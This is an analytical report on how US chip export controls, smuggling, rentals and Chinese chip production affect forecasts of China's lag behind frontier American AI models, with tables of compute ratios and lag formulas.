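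| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China and the US, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Import AI | Recent open and closed models, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

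A reasonable estimate of Chinese models' lag behind the frontier in 2026 is four to nine months, which is probably not much different from the earlier average. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best single figure because CAISI compared a Chinese model directly with the frontier across a set of tests.

The shorter figures may reflect a faster-rising frontier rather than China coming closer. Epoch AI's estimate of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, hardly different from the gap of about 9 points between the best American and Chinese models at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take seven months, but they took four because the frontier rose faster in 2026.

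OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training, show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A follower whose loss is 0.078 higher than the leader's would be three and a half years behind at the old speed and six months behind at the new one. The simple formula's assumption of steady growth is hard to defend after such a change.

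Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a few per cent can represent weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 and declared the gap effectively closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3 per cent in October. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag came one month after Stanford's figure.

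The lag also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites. Two government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), then tested its ability to attack computers and found that it could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Distillation could explain part of the difference, since it passes on the skills a developer chooses to copy.

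All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the latest of them scores well above its best public model. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, so the lag between the two sides' best models, released or not, could be longer or shorter than these comparisons suggest.

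### Why the lag does not reveal the effect of export controls

To measure the effect of the controls, a forecaster would need to know how far Chinese companies would have lagged without them. They would probably still have trailed, because they have less money. Brookings, an American think tank, attributes their shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US has a 6.4-fold advantage in new compute, which combines a 4-fold difference in spending with a 1.6-fold difference in price. Because the formula is logarithmic, the lag can be split between these two factors. If ideas are shared immediately and growth rates are the same as before, spending accounts for 5.5 months of the lag and the higher price for 1.9, or 7.4 months in total.

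The total is very close to the measured lag, but the match is partly luck, since the inputs are rough and describe countries instead of projects. The split between the controls and the spending gap is even less certain. If Chinese companies would have spent half as much as American ones without the controls, the controls also caused part of the spending gap, and their contribution rises to 4.6 months. The total lag is 7.4 months in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not show which split is right.

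Responses to the controls make the problem worse. A stricter rule could reduce China's compute while leading its companies to distil and smuggle more, and the lag might stay the same. China's share of the world's compute probably fell in 2026, but the models released that year depended largely on chips that developers had obtained earlier. If the smaller share affects the lag, the effect may not appear until 2027 or later.

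Statements from Chinese companies are some evidence that the controls hurt. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the US and named chip controls as a constraint, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But an analyst quoted in the article suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. The executives didn't estimate how much closer China would be without the controls.

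### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published its own forecast of the lag. In one scenario, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The scenarios are part of Anthropic's case for policies that would benefit the company. It competes with Chinese developers, accuses them of copying its models, and asks for government help in selling American AI abroad. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the scenarios.

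Anthropic's paper cites outside estimates, including one that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access. But the paper contains no quantitative model, so no equation or simulation connects that ratio to a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also gives no probabilities for the scenarios and does not say how much of the lead would come from chip controls and how much from stopping distillation.

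The formulas above can be used to check whether the numbers are plausible. With compute growing 3.4-fold a year and equally concentrated in both countries, an 11-fold compute gap gives a lead of 24 months if only compute matters, and 9 to 10 months if Chinese developers get every new idea immediately. A 12-month lead would require ideas to reach them about four months late, which seems achievable, but a 24-month lead would require a two-year delay, and nothing in the recent record suggests that anyone can keep algorithms secret for that long.

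The optimistic scenario therefore depends at least as much on stopping the flow of ideas and outputs as on restricting chips. Anthropic partly avoids this conclusion by arguing that algorithms are a product of compute, because companies find them by running experiments. It also says that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. Seven months later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Both statements can be true, since the first covers more than a decade, but recent years are a better guide for a 2028 forecast.

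## Which assumptions change the forecast gap most

Every input to the lag formula is uncertain, but errors in some inputs change the lag much more than errors in others. A forecaster can identify those inputs by changing one at a time and seeing how many months the lag moves. The illustrative calculation below uses published estimates, but some of the ranges are judgements.

### An illustrative test

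Epoch AI puts its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. It also says that the smuggling allegations on record, almost 300,000 H100e, equal a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from those sources. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the world total, the stocks at the end of 2025 are:

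United States: 0.72 × 22 million ≈ 15.8 million H100e

China: 1.2 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.9 million H100e

The ratio is about 8.5. Earlier sections used 1.7 million for China and 20 million for the world, which also give 8.5.

The test assumes that compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Dean expected for the leading company. This rate also suits whole countries, since Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At 3.4-fold growth, the lag is 21 months. If algorithms also become about three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the lag is 11 months. Both lags are longer than the four to nine months that evaluators measured in 2026, so the changes between cases are more useful than the lags.

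| Assumption | Range | US advantage | Change in lag at 3.4-fold growth | Change in lag at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | 10.6 to 5.7 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Licensed H200s | None to 890,000 | 8.5 to 5.8 | 4 months | 2 months |
| One year of Huawei's output | 250,000 to 1.4 million H100e | 7.5 to 4.9 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Rented compute | None to 1 million H100e | 8.5 to 5.5 | 4 months | 2 months |
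| Compute concentration | Scattered to merged | 17 to 2.6 | 19 months | 10 months |
| Yearly growth in chips | 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold | 8.5 | 7 months | 2 months |

The smuggling range is Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval. For Huawei, the low figure is Grunewald's forecast for 2026. The high figure is from Epoch AI, which estimates that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei would make only 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The low growth rate is You's figure for quarterly chip sales since 2024. In the last column, algorithms improve at the same rate in both growth cases.

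The H200 and Huawei rows add a year's supply to China's stock at the end of 2025. This slightly exaggerates their effect, because the stock grows during the year and each shipment becomes a smaller share of it.

In the rental row, the American stock is unchanged because many of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in Southeast Asia. If all the rented chips were in the United States, the ratio would fall to 5.2 instead of 5.5.

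### Why errors in chip counts shrink

Epoch AI's high estimate of smuggling is 5.5 times its low one, but switching from one to the other changes the lag by only three to six months. This is partly because smuggled chips make up only about a third of China's stock in the central case. Estimates of the whole stock range from 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e, a factor of 1.9.

The logarithm then reduces the effect further. If the American stock stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison:

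change in lag = ln(high Chinese stock ÷ low Chinese stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Doubling China's stock therefore shortens the lag by about seven months at 3.4-fold growth and by under four months at tenfold growth, whether the stock rises from 1 million to 2 million or from 3 million to 6 million. An error of 100,000 H100e, about the size of the CNAS estimate for smuggling in 2024, moves the lag by about two weeks.

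Newer evidence on smuggling also changes the lag by only a few months. The figure from Nanos and colleagues implies 1.5 to 2 million H100e. If all of these had arrived by the end of 2025, the lag would be four to five months shorter than in the central case at 3.4-fold growth. Some arrived in 2026, so the real difference is smaller.

Confusing China's share of AI chips with its share of computing performance can matter as much as all the uncertainty about smuggling. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing performance, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A forecaster who used the share of chips would overstate China's compute by a factor of 1.8, which is worth almost six months.

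The logarithm helps less when compute grows slowly, because the leader then needs longer to build up any given advantage:

| Yearly growth | Lag at a ratio of 8.5 | Change across the smuggling range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 63 months | 19 months |
| 2.5-fold | 28 months | 8 months |
| 3.4-fold | 21 months | 6 months |
| Tenfold | 11 months | 3 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 3 months |

Europe 2031 projects that growth in world compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. If algorithmic progress also slowed, an error in the chip count that hardly matters today would shift the forecast by a year or more.

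Some forecasts use compute directly rather than its logarithm. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its compute, which he estimates at nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Because the number of AI workers is proportional to the number of chips, this advantage would fall from 10.6-fold to 5.7-fold across the smuggling range.

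Research speed falls somewhere in between. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as its rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. If speed rises with a constant power of compute, the power is:

ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 = 0.51

Speed then grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the compute gap between labs varied in proportion to the national gap, the American lab's speed advantage would fall from about 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold across the range of smuggling estimates. How precisely a forecaster needs to count compute therefore depends on what it is used for.

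### Why concentration can outweigh smuggling

The share of each country's compute held by its leading project multiplies the whole ratio, whereas smuggling changes only one part of China's stock. In the AI Futures Project's figures for 2025, OpenAI has up to 13 per cent of American compute and DeepSeek has about 7 per cent of China's. With those shares, an 8.5-fold national gap becomes a 17-fold gap between projects. If China instead merged 67 per cent of its compute into one project and the leading American company had 20 per cent of American compute, the gap between projects would be 2.6-fold.

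No plausible change in chip supply affects the gap as much as concentration does. China would have 6.1 million H100e if smuggling, H200 deliveries, Huawei's output and rentals were all at the top of their ranges, and 1.7 million if all four were at the bottom. At 3.4-fold annual growth, that difference equals 12 months, compared with 19 for concentration.

The comparison slightly understates the importance of smuggling, because the two ranges describe different kinds of uncertainty. The smuggling range covers what may already have happened, while the concentration range runs from one company's position in 2025 to a merger that shows little sign of happening. Ruling out the merger would narrow the concentration range a lot.

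Even today's concentration of compute depends on which companies are compared. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, even with a national ratio of 9, whereas in the AI Futures Project's figures OpenAI has 5 to 10 times as much as DeepSeek. At Parrack's ratio, the Chinese lab is 12 months behind if compute grows 3.4-fold a year and six to seven months behind if it grows tenfold, which is within the range that evaluators measured.

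Some supply channels also make it easier than others for a developer to concentrate chips in one place. Epoch AI notes that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 roughly equalled xAI's total at the time. But they arrived in many separate lots, and no Chinese company is known to have gathered them. The chips ByteDance rents are already grouped in large clusters. A million rented H100e could therefore help the leading Chinese project more than a million smuggled ones, although both add the same amount to the national total.

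### Why ratios of 31, 8 and 5 can coexist

Published estimates of the American compute advantage over China range from about 3-fold to 49-fold. Two more appeared in late 2026. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls, starts from a sixfold gap.

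| US advantage | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 31 or 21 | IFP | Compute gained in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, using 4-bit arithmetic, TPP or 8-bit arithmetic |
| About 25 | Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |
| About 14 | Epoch AI | The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
| 9 | Parrack | The two countries' compute in 2026 |
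| 8.5 | The calculation above | Stocks at the end of 2025, without rentals |
| About 7 | Freedom Frequency | The two countries' compute capacity in late 2026 |
| 6 | Rhodium Group | Compute installed in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms |
| 5 | AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in each country from 2024 to 2027 |
| 3.5 | Parrack | A leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart |

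Changing what one counts can lower the ratio of new US compute to new Chinese compute from 31 to about 8. IFP projects that the United States will gain 5.17 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 19.6 million H100e at its conversion rate. It assumes that China will make 630,000 H100e and get none from abroad. Replacing the 630,000 with the 1.1 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output lowers the ratio to 18. If smugglers also bring in 480,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, it falls to 12.

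These are still ratios of flows. Adding the chips that each country already had gives:

(15.8 + 19.6) ÷ (1.86 + 1.1 + 0.48) ≈ 10

Counting another million H100e of rented compute for China lowers the ratio to 8. This result is approximate because the steps mix number formats slightly, but it shows that IFP's ratio of 31 and a ratio of 8 can describe the same year.

The ratio of 5 is harder to reconcile. The AI Futures Project gives China 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips, which would be 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 million in the test above. Adding rented chips to the test brings China's total to 2.9 million and the ratio to 5.5, but the AI Futures Project describes its figure as a share of chips, not of use. Part of the difference is therefore a real disagreement about how much compute China has.

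The lag formula compares stocks, so using a flow ratio in it can cause a large error. At 3.4-fold annual growth, a flow ratio of 31 would give a lag of 34 months, instead of the 21 months given by the stock ratio.

The formula can also test whether a compute ratio and a lag are consistent. Wang puts American models six to nine months ahead and American compute at seven times China's. For effective compute alone to explain that lead, it would have to grow between 13-fold and 49-fold a year. Sixfold algorithmic progress implies 20-fold growth, which is in that range, so Wang's two figures are compatible if Chinese developers get new ideas quickly.

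### When inputs move together

Changing one input at a time assumes the inputs are independent, which is often wrong. For example, smuggling tends to rise when licensed sales fall.

The American ban on Nvidia's H20 in 2025 gives a very rough idea of how strong this link is. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China had imported before the ban cost almost $18 billion and provided about 220,000 H100e. Nvidia expected to lose about $10.5 billion of sales between April and July, or 128,000 H100e at the same rate. The Financial Times reported $1 billion of smuggled chips for those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e, a third of the loss.

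The true offset share could be lower, because smugglers would have brought in some of those chips anyway. It could also be higher, because the Financial Times probably did not find every sale.

To see what the link does to a forecast, suppose that Chinese factories make 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and that smugglers bring in 200,000 if China also gets all 890,000 licensed H200s. China's stock at the end of the year is then 4.05 million H100e. What happens without the H200s depends on how the forecaster models smuggling:

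| Smuggling when no H200s arrive | Chinese stock without H200s | Effect of the H200s on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 per cent of other supply | 3.07 million H100e | 2.7 months |
| Stays at 200,000 H100e | 3.16 million H100e | 2.4 months |
| Rises to replace a third of the missing H200s | 3.46 million H100e | 1.6 months |

The effects are calculated for 3.4-fold growth. The H200s seem to have 1.7 times as large an effect when smuggling is a fixed percentage as when smugglers replace a third of the H200s.

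In a Monte Carlo simulation, such links also change how uncertain the total is. For two channels, the rule is:

variance of total = variance of A + variance of B + 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance between licensed imports and smuggling is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, as happens when one substitutes for the other. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 400,000 H100e. The standard deviation of their total is 566,000 if they are independent, 400,000 if their correlation is −0.5, and 693,000 if it is +0.5. A forecaster who ignores substitution will therefore make the range too wide.

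Licensed sales, smuggling and rentals could all shrink together, because a US administration that refuses licences may also spend more on catching smugglers and cut off rentals. The correlation between these channels is therefore not always negative. If Beijing blocks the licensed chips, as it did in 2026, American enforcement need not change. Modelling who restricts the sales, and what else they would do, is better than picking a single correlation.

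Chip supply may also affect how concentrated the chips are, because a severe shortage would give Beijing more reason to pool them. If it pooled them, a control that cut China's stock by a third could leave the country's largest project with more compute than before.

### Published tests of the controls

No published simulation seems to systematically vary all the main export-control inputs and report the resulting capability lag. Epoch AI simulates smuggling, and IFP calculates compute ratios for nine H200 export scenarios, but neither estimates the resulting lag.

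A December 2026 Rhodium Group study compares two American policies, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the US government enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, weak Chinese production | In 2030, strong Chinese production |
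|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The effect of policy depends on Chinese production, an interaction that changing one input at a time would miss. If production is weak, the strict policy raises the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17, which adds 12 months to the gap at 3.4-fold annual growth or about 6 at tenfold. If production is strong, it raises the ratio only from 3 to 5, which adds 5 months or about 3. Production also matters more under the strict policy because China then has few other sources of compute.

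The strict policy changes rentals, smuggling and licensed sales at once, so the four outcomes cannot show which matters most. But ending rentals would not by itself explain the rise from 6 to 12 in 2027. If rentals are 36 per cent of the compute Chinese companies use, as ChinaTalk estimates, ending them would raise a ratio of 6 to only about 9.4. The rest would have to come from chips that no longer reach China and from American growth.

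Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely move between the two policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls.

### The date of decisive AI progress

A forecast of the gap also needs a date, because the ratio could be very different in 2027 and 2035. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that the controls would favour the United States if the decisive advances came in 2027 or 2028, but that China would be in a strong position if they came in the 2030s.

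The AI Futures Project expected the United States' lead to depend on enforcement as well as the date. With weak enforcement, it expected a slight lead in 2027 that would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expected a large lead in 2027 that would last until 2035 or later. An early date therefore helps the United States mainly if enforcement stays weak. Strong enforcement matters more at later dates, provided it also slows China's own chip production.

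Rhodium Group's ratios fit this argument only if China concentrates its compute. The group's lowest American-to-Chinese compute ratio for 2030 is 3, which would be an 11-month lead if compute grew 3.4-fold a year. But if China merged its compute, as it does in AI 2027, and America did not, a national ratio of 3 would become a ratio of 0.9 between projects, eliminating the American lead.

Forecast dates have moved a lot in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A later update raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could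 replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

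Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of reaching that by November was less than 4 per cent. The new date depends on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

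If they are right, several inputs in the test hardly matter. A chip takes about one to two years to affect a new model, so most H200s sold or Ascends made in 2027 would come too late. China would have to rely mainly on the chips it already has and those it can rent. Uncertainty about past smuggling would still matter, and so would the American rule on remote access, which could cut off access to rented chips starting in February 2027.

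For a date in the 2030s, the order nearly reverses. Chips smuggled before 2026 would be old and a small part of the stock, and Chinese production would matter most. Rhodium Group likewise finds that Chinese production becomes the dominant variable towards 2030 under strict controls.

With a faster takeoff, each month of lag also represents a larger gap in effective compute. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year and progress became 1.7 times as fast, it would grow 50-fold a year. The same 8.5-fold lead in effective compute would then equal a lag of under 7 months instead of 11.

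Theft could also eliminate the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The important difference would then be how many copies each country could run, and taking a logarithm would no longer shrink errors in the chip count.

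## Responses that a fixed supply cut leaves out

The simplest way to model an export control is to subtract a fixed number of chips from China's supply. But a control also changes what people do. Smugglers look for new routes, Chinese engineers learn to work with fewer chips, chipmakers sell to other buyers, and Beijing may retaliate. Some of these responses narrow the American lead and others widen it, and they take from a few weeks to a decade.

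For responses that bring China more compute, the correction is:

net loss = initial cut × (1 − offset share)

The offset share is the fraction of a supply cut that other channels replace. It depends on prices, enforcement and time, so an estimate from one control may be wrong for the next.

### What changes the offset share

A shortage raises the price of chips, which attracts more supply from other channels and puts off some buyers. Let S be the compute China gets through those other channels and D the total it buys. The supply response is the percentage by which S grows when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the demand response is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small cut:

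offset share = (supply response × S) ÷ (supply response × S + demand response × D)

Suppose other channels provide 25 of every 100 units, with a supply response of 2 and a demand response of 1:

(2 × 25) ÷ (2 × 25 + 1 × 100) = 33%

If stricter enforcement halved the supply response, the offset share would fall to 20 per cent. If Chinese factories had several years to expand, and other channels came to provide 50 of the 100 units, the share would rise to 50 per cent.

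There are no good public estimates of either response for AI chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the incentive to smuggle is large.

The formula always gives less than 100 per cent, because prices would fall back if other channels replaced the whole cut. A forecaster who estimates separate offset shares for smuggling, rentals and domestic production can easily get a total above 100 per cent, which would mean the control had increased China's compute. That could happen if Beijing responded by investing heavily regardless of price, but a forecast should include it only as a deliberate assumption.

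Stricter controls can also raise the offset share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which lenient controls allow persistent evasion, while very strict ones speed up the rival's own innovation.

Stockpiles can delay the effects of export controls. In 2023, Oxford Economics' *Implications of US semiconductor export controls for China* forecast that most of the drag on Chinese growth would come late, after companies had used up their stocks and temporary waivers had expired. The offset share may therefore start high, fall as stockpiles run out, and rise again years later when new Chinese factories open.

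### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

During the H20 ban, smugglers reportedly sold chips equal to about a third of the sales Nvidia expected to lose. The share is much higher when measured against past imports. China had imported H20s equal to 220,000 H100e over roughly five quarters, or 44,000 a quarter. The ban lasted about one quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that the smuggling reported in that time also came to about 44,000 H100e, so by this measure smugglers seem to have replaced everything the ban stopped.

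The true share was probably much lower, partly because some of this smuggling would have happened anyway. In Epoch AI's model, about a third of 2024's smuggling, or roughly 52,000 H100e, took place in the last quarter, before the ban began. That figure includes undetected smuggling, so it is not directly comparable with the 44,000, but it shows that the 44,000 may not have been an increase.

The average of past imports is also a low baseline, because H20 sales were growing.

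The choice of unit matters even more. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, but Gupta, Walker and Reddie point out in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that it has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100's usual 80. An average quarter's imports of 44,000 H100e consisted of almost 300,000 chips, while the smugglers' 44,000 H100e came from about 24,000. The table counts every smuggled chip as having 192 gigabytes, like Nvidia's B200, although only about 55 per cent of them were B200s.

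| Measure | Legal H20s, average quarter | Reported smuggling during the ban | Most that smuggling replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 44,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e | 100% |
| Spending | $3.6 billion | $1 billion | 28% |
| Memory | 28 million gigabytes | 4.6 million gigabytes | 16% |

Chinese companies had been paying about $82,000 per H100e for H20s, compared with about $23,000 for the smuggled chips. They would hardly have paid 3.6 times as much if they wanted only processing speed. They were also paying for memory, which matters most when a model is serving users, and for a legal product with Nvidia's support.

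The chips reported as smuggled replaced between none and all of an average quarter's H20s for training, and at most about a sixth for inference. These limits exclude any smuggling that reporters did not find.

The end of the ban gave no clear second measurement, because Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed it again, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

### Doing more with fewer chips

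Scarcity also gives engineers a reason to use chips more efficiently. The best example is DeepSeek, which trained on a few thousand H800s. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek divided the work among the chips differently so that the slow links held them back less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as part of a wider pattern of Chinese developers innovating under constraint.

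Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that better software has made limits on hardware largely futile. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent trained on H20s and released in November 2024. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text. It also did most calculations with 16-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software split the model across many chips.

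Tencent's example shows that a company can train a good model on H20s, but not that it can do so cheaply. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its rated processing speed is only about 15 per cent of the H100's. On that measure, Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to match one H100.

Most of these techniques also have little to do with export controls. Google introduced the 16-bit format in 2019, American companies use mixture-of-experts models too, and Gupta and colleagues compare Tencent to American university labs that cannot get enough good chips. A method that both countries use raises China's effective compute without closing its gap with the United States.

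A forecaster should therefore count only the efficiency that scarcity caused and American companies have not copied. The AI Futures Project's price estimate implies that the controls cut Chinese chip purchases by 37.5 per cent. If Chinese developers became 20 per cent more efficient than their rivals as a result, their effective compute would be:

0.625 × 1.2 = 0.75

The loss would then be 25 per cent instead of 37.5 per cent, so the offset share would be one third. Cancelling the cut would take a 60 per cent efficiency advantage.

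Such an advantage in efficiency would narrow the gap within about a year, the time it takes to develop and train a model. It would be hard to keep, because ideas spread in both directions and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Scarcity also leaves fewer chips for the experiments that produce new ideas. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not, which suggests that efficiency helped Chinese developers stay close but did not make up for everything they lacked.

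### Faster investment in Chinese chips

Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand. Cambricon, a Huawei competitor, reported in August 2025 that its revenue had grown by more than 4,000 per cent, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). The newsletter *Weekly* quotes a Bernstein Research forecast that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026.

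According to ICLE, an American law and economics centre, sceptics such as the analyst Ben Thompson worry that China will have time to build its own chip industry if the most important AI advances are ten or more years away. The controls would then mainly have cost Nvidia money and made China self-sufficient in chips sooner.

China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, and Oxford Economics also describes self-sufficiency as an existing Chinese ambition. Beijing's obstruction of the licensed H200s in 2026 is further evidence of this ambition. A forecaster who attributes all Chinese chip investment to American controls will overstate how self-defeating the controls are.

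Even that extreme assumption has a limited effect in 2026. China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If it could buy the same share of Nvidia's planned output, it would get about 4.3 million H100e at IFP's conversion rate. Chinese factories will make about 1.1 million. If none of that production would have existed without the controls, the offset share from investment would be about 26 per cent. If half would have existed anyway, the offset share would be 13 per cent.

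Chinese companies' computing capacity also grew more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI estimates, quoted in *Weekly*, put their stock at 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is growth of 2.2-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for world capacity. Any investment the controls caused had not yet been enough for China to keep pace.

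Investment induced by the controls should narrow the gap slowly, with most of the effect after 2028, because Chinese memory production must grow first and equipment controls limit how much capacity extra money can buy. By the mid-2030s this could be the largest response, but forecasters have very little evidence about its size.

### Chips that American buyers get instead

When chip factories are full, the chips that China cannot buy go to other customers, which widens the compute gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a two-part strategy of controlling exports and building more compute in the United States and partner countries, and redirected chips help with both parts.

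The effect on the lag is small, however. Take the 890,000 H200s that the US rule would have allowed, and suppose that American companies get three-quarters of them, the share IFP assumes. Starting from the stocks at the end of 2025, and with compute growing 3.4-fold a year:

| Change | Effect on stock | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| China does not get the chips | 1.9 million H100e instead of 2.8 million | 3.8 months longer |
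| US companies get three-quarters of them | 16.5 million H100e instead of 15.8 million | 0.4 months longer |

A given number of chips matters much less to the country that already has many. American buyers would benefit somewhat more if the factories made Blackwells instead of H200s.

Redirection also takes time. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell finished H20s to American companies when the ban took effect. It could use the factory capacity for other chips, but those would arrive months later. If Nvidia would not have made the chips without Chinese demand, or if American data centres lacked the power to run more, cutting off China would add nothing to American compute.

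### Lost sales and research

Chipmakers pay for research out of their revenue, so losing Chinese customers could slow the development of American chips. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, modelled this effect for a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. The model assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign competitors can take over the lost sales.

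ITIF estimates that American chip companies would then spend 24 per cent less on research, a cut of $14 billion. Their foreign competitors would gain about $76 billion in sales in the first year, including $21 billion for South Korean companies and $9 billion for mainland Chinese ones. The research cut is about 18 per cent of the lost sales, roughly the result of assuming that research budgets shrink in proportion to revenue.

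This is a poor estimate of what the AI chip controls do. It covers a total break in trade for every kind of semiconductor, and the United States does use the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. There is also some evidence that earlier controls did no such damage. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a 2024 CSIS study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. But any effect on research could take more than two years to appear, and the study came out before the H20 ban.

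A model that counts both Nvidia's lost revenue and the redirected chips in full counts some chips twice, because the two effects are partly alternatives. If Nvidia sells a chip to Microsoft instead of Alibaba, American compute grows and Nvidia keeps the revenue. If nobody else wants the chip, Nvidia loses the revenue and American compute stays the same.

Makers of chipmaking equipment probably find it harder to replace Chinese customers, because another factory has to be ready for the machines. Applied Materials expected a new export rule to cost it $710 million in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal headline in The Wire China.

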